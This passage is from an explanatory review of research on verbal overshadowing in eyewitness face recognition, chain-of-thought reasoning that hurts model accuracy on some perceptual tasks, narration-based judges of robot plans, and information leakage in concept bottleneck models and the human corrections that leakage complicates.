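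Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) lists both successful and failed replications, and cites a 2001 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found a small average effect. In 2012 the psychologist Gregory Francis suggested that the effect might simply reflect journals' preference for positive findings.

Dozens of laboratories then repeated the experiment for the *Registered Replication Report* (2014), using a procedure fixed in advance. Schooler (2014) recounts in *Turning the Lens* that the first protocol mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the film instead of 20 minutes later. Before analysing any results, the team added a second round with the original timing, which made the project more informative. The table's identification rates for the 1990 experiments and the replication come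 from *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* by Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes.

| Share who picked the robber | No description | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, described straight after the film | 71% | 49% |
| 2014, described straight after the film | 55% | 51% |
| 1990, described 20 minutes later | 64% | 39% |
| 2014, described 20 minutes later | 54% | 38% |

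In the replication, describing the robber immediately lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, and doing so after a delay lowered them by 16. The delayed effect is too large and consistent to be a product of publication bias. The immediate effect is much weaker than the 1990 experiment suggested. The reduction was likely between 1 and 7 points, and in 10 of the 31 laboratories, people who had described the robber made correct identifications more often than those who had not.

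The two rounds don't show why timing matters. Delaying the description gave participants longer to forget the face, but it also removed the gap between the description and the line-up. As Schooler notes, either change could have caused the larger loss.

### Worse memory or more caution

Suppose a witness remembers the robber well but finds the face surprisingly hard to describe. The difficulty makes the witness more cautious, so they pick someone only if they are very sure and say "not there" more often. If every line-up contains the robber, each "not there" is a mistake, and the witness's memory seems to have got worse. But in a line-up without the robber, the same caution would make the witness less likely to pick an innocent person. Researchers need both kinds of line-up to tell whether describing a face has made people worse at distinguishing the guilty from the innocent or only less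 willing to choose.

The 1990 experiments and the replication used only line-ups that contained the robber. In the replication, describing the robber led to more "not there" answers but no more identifications of the wrong person, which hints that describing him made participants more cautious. But Schooler points out that one of the original experiments found lower accuracy even when participants had to pick someone. Caution can't explain that result, although the experiment used photographs instead of the film.

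Wilson and colleagues repeated both timings with almost 3,900 participants and left the robber out of about half of the tests. Two of their experiments used line-ups of six photographs. In the other two, participants saw a single photograph and said whether it was the robber.

They measured discrimination by combining correct and false identifications at every level of confidence. With single photographs, the score is the chance that a witness would be more confident in identifying a picture of the robber than a picture of an innocent person, so guessing would score 0.5. The line-up scores cover only part of the range and are much smaller, so they are comparable only with each other.

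| Test and time of description | Correct identifications: none / described | False identifications: none / described | Discrimination: none / described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line-up, straight after the film | 49% / 52% | 11% / 9% | 0.153 / 0.183 |
| Line-up, 20 minutes later | 62% / 38% | 9% / 7% | 0.155 / 0.096 |
| Single photograph, straight after the film | 65% / 57% | 29% / 18% | 0.735 / 0.756 |
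| Single photograph, 20 minutes later | 68% / 43% | 25% / 17% | 0.77 / 0.70 |

An immediate description did not measurably reduce discrimination in either test. With single photographs, correct identifications fell by 8 points and false identifications fell by 11, because people had become more cautious without becoming worse at telling the faces apart. A test with only guilty suspects would have shown only the first drop, which could have been mistaken for overshadowing. After a delayed description, discrimination fell in both tests by more than chance would explain.

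The immediate line-up experiment used students from one university and the delayed one used a more varied group, so the two timings are not strictly comparable. However, the difference in participants is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the single-photograph experiments drew on the same student population and found it too.

Describing the robber reduced the number of witnesses who correctly identified him far more than it reduced the accuracy of highly confident identifications. In the delayed line-ups, highly confident identifications of a suspect were correct 91% of the time after a description and 95% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. With single photographs, the figure was 87% either way.

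### What the descriptions were worth to other people

Wilson and colleagues suspected that the delayed descriptions did more harm because they were vaguer. They chose ten words that could help distinguish the robber from the other men in the photographs, such as "jaw", "cheek" and "wavy", and ten that fitted everyone, such as "white" and "male". The distinguishing words appeared 1,992 times in the immediate descriptions and 1,753 times in the delayed ones, although there were slightly more delayed descriptions. The count of generic words did not change reliably. The drop in distinguishing words was modest, and the researchers picked the words themselves.

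They then had 128 people who had never seen the film each read one description and try to pick the robber from eight photographs. Of those who read an immediate description, 14% chose correctly, compared with 3% of those who read a delayed one. That is about nine people versus two, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Guessing among eight photographs would be right 12.5% of the time, so even the better descriptions were hardly more useful than a guess. In the 2014 replication, people who had watched the film and described nothing picked the robber more than half the time. The readers had only text to work from, like a judge that receives only narrations of a robot's plans.

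Line-ups are an especially hard test of a description because the other people in them are chosen to resemble the suspect. A robot's candidate plans can also resemble one another, as in the cup example, where all six show the same arm picking up the same cup.

### Why describing a face might do harm

One explanation is that the description interferes with the visual memory. The witness writes that the robber had a thin face, later remembers the words as well as the face, and looks for a thin-faced man in the line-up. Chin and Schooler call this the content account, because it attributes the harm to what the person wrote. It predicts that the harm will be greatest in people who can perceive more than they can put into words.

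Melcher and Schooler tested this prediction with wine in 1996. Participants tasted a wine, described it or did something else, and then tried to pick it out from others. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in regular drinkers with no wine training. Trained drinkers had the vocabulary for what they tasted, while people who did not drink wine had noticed little that a description could distort. The groups may have differed in other ways, so in 2004 the same researchers trained people to recognise mushrooms. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition in people who had practised telling mushrooms apart by sight, but improved it in people who had learned the concepts used to classify them.

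Overshadowing also depends on how much people are pressed to write. Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the strongest overshadowing when participants had to fill 25 lines, even if they had to guess. Chin and Schooler add that the difficult task might also have made people less confident, so this result could partly reflect caution.

The original visual memory seems to survive being described in words. *Attenuating verbal overshadowing*, by Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, describes an experiment in which giving people less time for recognition reduced the impairment. This would make sense if people first consult an accurate visual memory and only then the version influenced by their words.

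Interference from the words cannot fully explain the effect, however. Many studies found no relationship between the quality of a description and how well its writer recognised the face. Describing one thing can also impair recognition of another that the description never mentioned. In an experiment by Dodson and colleagues, participants saw a man and a woman, and describing either one impaired recognition of both. Westerman and Larsen found that describing a car made people worse at recognising a face.

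These results suggest that describing something changes how people look at what they see next. Listing features encourages them to inspect the nose or chin separately, while recognising a face may depend more on the whole. If this way of looking persists into the line-up, it should do most harm when the line-up immediately follows the description. The 2014 results fit that prediction, but they also fit the idea that people write vaguer descriptions after a delay.

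A third explanation is greater caution. People who had described the robber were more cautious in all four of Wilson and colleagues' comparisons, but greater caution doesn't explain the loss of discrimination after a delay. More than one of these processes probably contributes, and Chin and Schooler propose a framework that allows for this.

### When describing a face helps

Some experiments find the opposite effect, called verbal facilitation. In these experiments, people typically see a series of faces and describe each one while it is shown or just afterwards. They later recognise the faces better than people who counted backwards instead.

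Researchers disagree about why describing a face can help people remember it. Preparing to describe a face may make people examine more of it, or help them process it as a whole. The description may also add meaning to the face or make the experience of seeing it easier to recall. Weatherford, Meltzer and colleagues (2020), in *Never forget a face*, tested recall using composites that combined the inner part of one studied face with the outer part of another. Participants had to accept these composites in one test because the parts were familiar, and reject them in another because the combination was new. Describing the faces helped in both tests, so it had not simply strengthened a sense of familiarity or drawn attention to separate features at the expense of the whole.

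Writing a description therefore tends to help when people can still see what they are describing or it has just disappeared, and to hurt when they have to reconstruct a face from memory some time later.

### Giving reasons and thinking aloud

People can also describe their own preferences badly. In a 1991 experiment by Wilson and Schooler, participants tasted and rated strawberry jams. Some first listed and analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Chin and Schooler report that these participants' ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters than the other participants' ratings did. One interpretation is that people emphasise reasons that are easy to express, even if other qualities matter more to their enjoyment. Agreement with experts is only a rough measure of good judgement, though, since a person can like a jam that experts don't.

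A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons between people who spoke while doing a task and people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud, which means saying whatever comes to mind without trying to explain it, had no measurable effect on accuracy. Telling people to describe or explain their thoughts improved accuracy on average.

The jam result therefore looks like an exception, since explaining generally helps. The effect depends on the task, because explaining can reveal a missing step in a calculation, but a taste has no steps. In a separate study, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks found that speaking while solving problems harmed performance on puzzles that depend on sudden insight but not on those that people can solve analytically.

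Chain of thought has no exact human equivalent. People who think aloud report thoughts they would probably have had anyway, whereas each step a language model writes becomes part of the input for its next step and its answer. A model's written reasoning therefore has more opportunity than a person's thinking aloud to improve or worsen the answer.

### Six human weaknesses tested in models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave AI models six kinds of task on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking worsens people's performance. The models answered either directly or after writing a chain of thought. On three of the tasks, they did clearly worse with a chain of thought.

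One task tested whether the models could pick up hidden patterns. They saw 15 strings of letters that followed unstated rules and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. People can often sense such patterns without being able to state the rules. The face task was closer to the robbery experiment. The models saw one computer-generated face and had to choose the same person from five other pictures. All the faces matched on race, gender, age group, eye colour, and hair length, colour and type, so a description of these obvious features would fit every face.

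| Model | Letter strings, direct | Letter strings, after reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The largest reported loss on the letter strings is 36.3 points, but it comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7% on a sample where GPT-4o scored 94.0% without reasoning. GPT-4o's own 23-point drop when it reasoned is better evidence. Four Llama models also lost 2 to 9 points, leaving Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the only exception.

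All six models tested on faces did worse after reasoning, although two scored below chance even without it and often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 3 percentage points, but its mistakes more than doubled, from 11 to 26 in 500. The losses persisted when the wrong faces were easier to rule out and when the models only had to say whether two pictures showed the same person.

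In the third task, the models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten, and the number plate identified each vehicle. The models saw the right answer after each guess and repeated the list until they made no mistakes or had completed 15 rounds. Reasoning greatly slowed their learning. GPT-4o needed an average of 12.5 rounds with reasoning and 2.9 without, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.4 and 2.3, and Claude 3 Opus 5.5 and 2.4. GPT-4o often got stuck at eight out of ten, apparently because it kept returning to the general rule in its reasoning and overlooked the exceptions.

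Explicitly telling the models to match number plates removed this disadvantage. They had been reasoning from the wrong evidence, and better instructions could correct that. Similar guidance helped much less with the letter strings, perhaps because there was no simple feature to point to.

### Why the other three tasks were different

On the remaining tasks, the models did not share the limitation that probably makes verbal thinking harmful for people.

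In a logic task, people who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. The original participants had no training in logic, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about it. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53% to 94% on one set of statements and Llama 3.1 70B's from 56% to 82%. It lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which did fairly well without it, by about 4 to 8 percentage points on the two larger sets.

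Another task asked how much water to put in an empty cup so that, when it and a second cup tilt together, water reaches both rims at the same angle. People do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason about it in words. The models had no experience of tilting cups, so they had no intuition about the movement for reasoning to disrupt. With reasoning, their accuracy changed by between −8 and +2 points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

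The last task was choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People saw each feature for only a few seconds and had to rely on memory, while the models could reread the whole list. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly best. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell sharply, but mainly because it often failed to give a final answer.

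Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they made to adapt the tasks for models could also explain why these three tasks did not show the human pattern. To test whether human weaknesses help predict where models will fail, they compared their results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chain of thought. None of 100,000 random samples from the earlier results showed as large an average loss. That test treats their 50 results as independent, but many come from different models doing the same task. Because there were only six tasks and three showed the effect, human experiments can usefully suggest where chain of thought might hurt models but can't reliably confirm it.

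### Longer reasoning about pictures

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, but later studies find similar problems. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought on 12 kinds of visual task. Chain of thought lowered average performance by 4.8 points on counting objects and 4.6 points on locating them, but raised it by 6.1 points on mathematics and 4.9 points on tasks that involve several images.

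In the tasks with several images, the models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. A robot's judge does much the same when it compares six narrated plans. Describing each image may be worthwhile when the hard part is comparing images, even though similar text makes a model worse at counting what is in a single image.

Jin and colleagues also divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and looked for places where the model reconsidered something. Doubts about the reasoning became more common until about halfway, then less common. Doubts about what was in the picture fell steadily, and the models' attention to the picture decreased as their text grew. When the researchers hid a crucial part of the picture, the models expressed doubt more often but still rarely declined to answer.

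*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) adds that models shift their attention to irrelevant parts of the picture when they reason. They attended more to the relevant parts when they answered correctly. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the misplaced attention caused the errors.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers as they keep reasoning. They interrupted each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer immediately. If one of these early answers was right but the final one was wrong, they counted the case as harmful overthinking. In one example, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five.

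Across five models, harmful overthinking affected 4% to 8% of questions in AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 7% to 14% of questions in MMStar, a broader visual test. Visual mistakes, such as the missing bricks, accounted for 45% to 65% of the cases on AI2D, and most of the others were errors of logic. These shares are approximate because another AI model classified the cases.

The measure probably exaggerates how often a model loses an answer it really had, because a model that switches between four options will sometimes pick the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter less on questions without answer options, yet harmful overthinking was more common there (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), though the questions without options may also have been harder.

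Reasoning also did not make these models worse overall. On AI2D, their final answers were between 0.4 and 1.2 points more accurate with reasoning than without it, though errors introduced along the way cancelled much of the possible gain. Ending the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Two other models also lost correct answers on purely written questions, so words displacing pictures cannot be the only cause.

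In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how counting accuracy changes with reasoning length. They altered pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a leg to a puma or a stripe to the Adidas logo. Five models counted perfectly in the original pictures, but only 17% of their answers about the altered ones were right, and about three-quarters gave the usual number.

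For three models that reason before answering, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. The models kept giving the usual number less often during the decline, so the added mistakes must have been of other kinds. But the researchers did not control the length of the reasoning. Models may write more about harder pictures, which would produce the same decline even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

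However, when one of the models, o4-mini, could crop and enlarge the picture, its accuracy kept rising the longer it worked. It used these tools on only 30% of the questions, so its overall accuracy improved by 2 points. Still, the contrast suggests that extra time is more useful when a model spends some of it looking at the picture again.

### Which explanations apply to a judge of predicted outcomes

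A witness describes a face from memory, which fades during the delay, whereas a model judging a predicted grasp can have the picture available throughout. Liu and colleagues' face test had no delay either, yet the models still lost accuracy, so forgetting cannot be the reason. Caution is not a good explanation either, because the right face was always among the five and the models had to pick one.

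Fading memory matters only for systems that discard the original. An agent that replaces old screenshots with captions and later redescribes those captions will lose detail at each stage, much as a witness does over time. A robot that describes a prediction as soon as the world model makes it is more like someone describing a face still in view. The human evidence gives little reason to expect harm from that step alone, as long as the model writing the description can put the important details into words.

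Overshadowing also requires an original impression for the words to interfere with. A judge that sees only the narrations has none, so it is best compared with the 128 people who read a stranger's description and did hardly better than guessing. They lacked information that no change in how they approached the line-up could have recovered.

Narration could mislead a judge that sees it alongside the prediction. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave six vision-language models pictures and text that disagreed. An ideal judge would rely more on whichever source was more reliable. The models adjusted in the right direction, but only 11% to 82% as much as they should have, and many answers copied the text. If the picture shows fingers on the rim and the narration reads "handle", the judge may follow the narration.

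Xie and Alanwar also found that a robot policy may learn to ignore one source entirely. One policy followed its instruction 97% of the time in a scene where only the instruction identified the task. In scenes where the layout of the objects had always been enough to identify the task, the policy never carried out an instruction that conflicted with the layout. A judge trained on narrations that always match the pictures might similarly learn to use only one of them. Training it on some deliberately mismatched pairs would reward it for checking both.

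Writing a description may also change how the judge looks at a picture, since models pay less attention to pictures as they write. In people, the best evidence for such a change is that describing one thing makes them worse at recognizing another. A similar test for models would have the judge describe an unrelated picture before it examines the grasp. The closest existing result suggests that such a change isn't the main cause of the harm. In Li and Zhang's experiment, an unrelated caption did much less harm than a caption of the picture itself, so the content of the words seems to have mattered more than their presence. But the model was given the unrelated caption, and writing one might have a different effect.

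Narration may make a judge more cautious, an effect that is easy to test for but also easy to overlook. If every set of plans contains a good one, a judge that rejects too many will seem unable to tell good grasps from bad, so some sets need to contain only bad plans, like line-ups without the robber. Yuan and colleagues' robot faced five such scenarios out of 20, but all of its judges read narrations. Running the same scenarios with a judge that sees only the predicted pictures would show whether the words change how well it distinguishes the plans or just how willing it is to accept one.

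The wine and mushroom experiments suggest that describing things in words is most likely to cause trouble when a system can represent more than it can describe. In an extreme case from *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained models to draw abstract visual concepts with invented names. The models could draw new combinations of the concepts accurately, but when they described the same concepts in words, even the best result for shapes was only about 23% correct.

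This is a reason to teach the describing model the task's vocabulary, as Wu and colleagues did. Where no good vocabulary exists, the judge should decide from the prediction itself rather than from a description of it.

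## Concept bottleneck models

Researchers can give a model the vocabulary for a task by fixing the terms before training. A concept bottleneck model predicts whether each named concept is present in its input, then predicts a label from those concepts alone. In the cup example, the concepts could be "holds the handle" and "grips firmly", and the label could be whether the cup will slip. This resembles a text bottleneck in which the narrating model fills in a form instead of writing a sentence. Because the form never changes, researchers can measure how much information an entry carries beyond its plain meaning, which is much harder with free text.

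### From input to concepts to label

The idea is older than modern neural networks, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave it its current form. A model g converts the input x, such as an X-ray, into a list of concept scores ĉ. Another model f converts the scores into a predicted label ŷ:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Training requires examples in which people have recorded the true concepts c as well as the true label y. There are three common ways to use them:

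- In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts from the input, while f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Once the model is in use, f has to work with g's predictions, including mistakes it never met in training.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- In joint training, g and f learn together by minimising (label error) + λ × (concept error).

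The number λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. If λ is very small, training can improve the model's label predictions by making the concept scores no longer match their names.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tried the design on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. For the X-rays, the model predicted arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

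| Training | Birds: wrong species | Knees: typical error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by at least 2.4 percentage points on the bird task but did not lower it on the knee task, where the concepts are the ones radiologists use for grading.

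The attraction of the design is that a person can correct the concept scores. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored an artefact as a bone spur, she can change that score and f will recalculate the grade. The researchers simulated this by substituting the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained models had the lowest error once all the concepts were correct, since their f had learned from true values. But in one joint model with a small λ, replacing every score with the true value made the predictions slightly worse, evidently because its f had learned to use the scores as something other than measures of the named concepts.

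Correcting concept values also improved the bird predictions, though Koh and colleagues call those results optimistic. They had given every bird of a species the same concept values, so a complete list of correct values practically identifies the species. Their simulated expert also never made a mistake.

In another test, each bird species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the concept models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. If a fixed vocabulary suits the task, it can therefore make a judge less likely to rely on some coincidences in its training data.

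### How a correct concept score can give away the answer

Concept scores usually run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "present". Take the invented slip rates from the earlier worked example. Suppose a jointly trained model gives these scores for "holds the handle":

| | Cup will stay put | Cup will slip |
|---|---|---|
| Handle grasp | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rim grasp | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model identifies the grasp place perfectly. But f can also learn that scores near the middle mean a slip, and so predict every slip. It could have been right 70% of the time using the grasp place alone. The extra information about slipping in the scores is leakage.

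A person looking at the scores is unlikely to notice this. Both 0.6 and 0.9 mean "present", and people will naturally read 0.6 as less confident, since such scores are supposed to express confidence. Correcting a score can therefore do harm. Suppose the model gives 0.4 to a handle grasp that is about to slip, and a person changes the score to 1. The new score correctly records that the hand is grasping the handle, but it removes the warning about the slip, so f will treat it like a 0.9 and predict that the cup will stay put.

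*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model predicts that someone is male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) isolates this effect with artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. Models that passed on numerical concept scores still predicted the label accurately. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should with uninformative concepts.

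### Measuring leakage

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores provide about the label when the true concepts are already known:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, Ĉ)

In the cup example, someone who knows the true grasp place still has 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the slip. Learning the score as well removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.85 bits. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because g computes the score from the whole input, not from the true concept. The researchers estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing their average penalties. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell as they should, but a few were negative, which is impossible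 for real leakage.

A concept's score can also contain extra information about other concepts. The score for "holds the handle" might reveal whether the grip is firm, for instance. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this interconcept leakage separately from leakage about the task. Their task score for concept i is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

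which is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the predicted score removes beyond what the true concept would. For the cup, it is (0.97 − 0.12) / 0.97, or about 0.87. The interconcept score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts.

Neither kind of leakage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. Two of their models, which differed only in λ, identified every concept and every label correctly in pictures of simple shapes. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed perfect and the other's accuracy dropped to about 33%. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task score and such drops in accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage about the task was usually the more important kind.

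Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to several design choices. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Leakage increased when f was too simple to combine the concepts properly, and when the scores could express more than the yes-or-no labels they stood for. Removing needed concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons.

### Why ordinary training leaves the bottleneck open

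Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that we should expect a concept's score to contain more than the concept, because training rewards the score for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In principle, the score for "holds the handle" could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the training objective. Training even encourages scores to include extra information, because that information often helps to predict the label.

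Their clearest demonstration uses MPI3D, a set of pictures in which the model has to name an object's shape. The concepts were other properties of the scene, which are weak evidence about shape. The ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 24% for a model restricted to yes-or-no concepts, so most of the ordinary model's success must have come from information outside the concepts. Its internal scores also removed 28% of the uncertainty about the object's horizontal position beyond what the concepts accounted for, and 7% of the uncertainty about its vertical position, which had nothing to do with the task.

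### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before f receives it, which produces what researchers call hard concepts. In the cup example, 0.6 and 0.9 both become "yes", so the warning disappears. Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, although repeated yes-or-no predictions with random variation recovered some of it in the 2022 experiment with artificial data.

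Even hard concepts can leak information. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in hard models whose parts they had trained independently, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that irrelevant yes-or-no concepts can still pass on unintended information. A long list of yes-or-no answers can encode additional information.

Almudévar and colleagues propose an information penalty instead. During training, it pulls each internal score towards a fixed value that depends only on the true concept, such as 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Any variation among handle grasps then increases the penalty, so the model keeps that variation only if it improves label prediction enough to compensate. The table gives accuracy on the final task for three of their datasets. The hard-concept row uses a variant that also accounts for how concepts depend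 on one another.

| Model | Object shapes (MPI3D) | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard concepts | 24.2% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak information penalty | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong information penalty | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

The loss in accuracy depends on how much the concepts reveal about the label. Accuracy fell by two to five points for everyday objects and birds, where the concepts were informative, and by 75 points for the shapes. The researchers don't consider this a defect, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. But the penalty didn't always reduce leakage much. On CIFAR-10, the strong version lowered accuracy by more than three points and reduced the measured leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

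A third option is to accept that the concepts are incomplete and give f a side channel that carries information directly from the input. Accuracy recovers, but the concept list no longer accounts for the prediction. Koh and colleagues also point out that a person who corrects one concept can't be sure of changing how the model treats it, because the side channel may contain the same concept in another form. A text supplement has this structure by design. If someone corrects "handle" to "rim" in a narration, the judge may still rely on a picture from which it concluded "handle".

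### The argument for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers have been wrong to treat leakage as something to eliminate. A model without leakage can be accurate only if its list of concepts captures everything in the input that matters for the label, and real lists almost never do. A list for classifying animals that omits "scales" will fail on reptiles, however well the model learns the other concepts. Labelling concepts is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Generating the list with a language model helps, but such systems still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks, so their lists must be missing something too. Designers then have to accept a less accurate model or let the missing information reach the prediction some other way.

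The paper's answer is "benign leakage", which has two conditions. The scores must preserve the information about the label that the concept list lacks, and each concept must have its own component, so that correcting it leaves the rest unchanged. In the cup example, the model would store "handle: yes" in one place and its evidence about slipping in another. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the label error that remains when every concept has its true value. A model can reduce this error only by using the true concepts well and keeping useful additional information separate from them.

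The main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. One model, trained independently and without leakage, had only those concepts. The other also had a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers and was trained with the new term. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, but the model with the side channel identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the model without leakage. It also benefited from corrections. For each species, the researcher compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two separately trained copies of the model without leakage. Without the new term, the overlap was 2.0.

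That overlap is only weak reassurance, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The side-channel model was right about at least a quarter of the birds where the other was wrong, probably because of the unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain such predictions, but replies that a model without leakage would provide no better explanation and would get more of the birds wrong. The paper also concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the concept list is incomplete. The new term restored the response in the models tested.

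### Whether a person can still correct the model

On the opposing view, an explanation is of little use in medicine if nobody can act on it safely. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode spread in the score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that score also changes the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the correction.

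Separating the concept from the remainder would solve this part of the problem, but the doctor still couldn't dispute the remainder. If the model has wrongly inferred that the cancer has spread, the list has no entry to correct. Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task is unsuitable for this kind of model when even a flexible classifier can't predict the label from the true concepts and no more concepts are available. Espinosa Zarlenga would build the model anyway and treat its explanation as partial.

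They also disagree about what a successful correction proves. Espinosa Zarlenga treats improvement after corrections as a test of whether a model uses its concepts properly. Some models represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction switches between them. Parisini and colleagues found that training such a model on simulated corrections can put more information about the label in whichever list matches the truth. Switching to that list then improves the prediction partly because of the extra information, not because the model uses the concept properly. They found this on two of five datasets, including the birds dataset. The criticism doesn't apply directly to the model with 500 extra numbers, which has no paired lists, but researchers still need more evidence than rising accuracy to show that a model uses its concepts properly.

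The new training term also assumes a complete set of correct concepts, while a busy person will probably fix only one or two. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) examines the harm such partial corrections can do. A designer should therefore test the model with the few corrections that people would realistically make.

The choice of model for judging robot plans depends on how people use the list of facts. If a person approves a grasp because every listed fact looks safe, the verdict should depend only on those facts. If the person uses the list only to supply a hint, such as that the handle is oily, a leaky model that responds properly to hints may be better.

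### Concepts added after training

Few designers can pay people to label every concept in every picture. A cheaper method takes an already trained image model and adds a small layer that converts the model's internal numbers into concept scores. The layer learns from a different set of labelled pictures or from labels supplied by a vision-language model. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) examined whether these scores measure the concepts they are named after, which is a question of descriptive faithfulness.

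They first replaced the concepts with random mixtures of the internal numbers. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures of 100 kinds of objects, these mixtures gave nearly the same accuracy as an equal number of real concepts. Enough random mixtures preserve most of the original information, and the final classifier can learn to recover it. High accuracy on the task is therefore not evidence that a score named "striped" is related to stripes.

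To test the meanings directly, they used computer-generated objects in 36 classes, with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared the usual final classifier, which learns from whatever scores it receives, with a fixed classifier that applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Trained classifier | Correct fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
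| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

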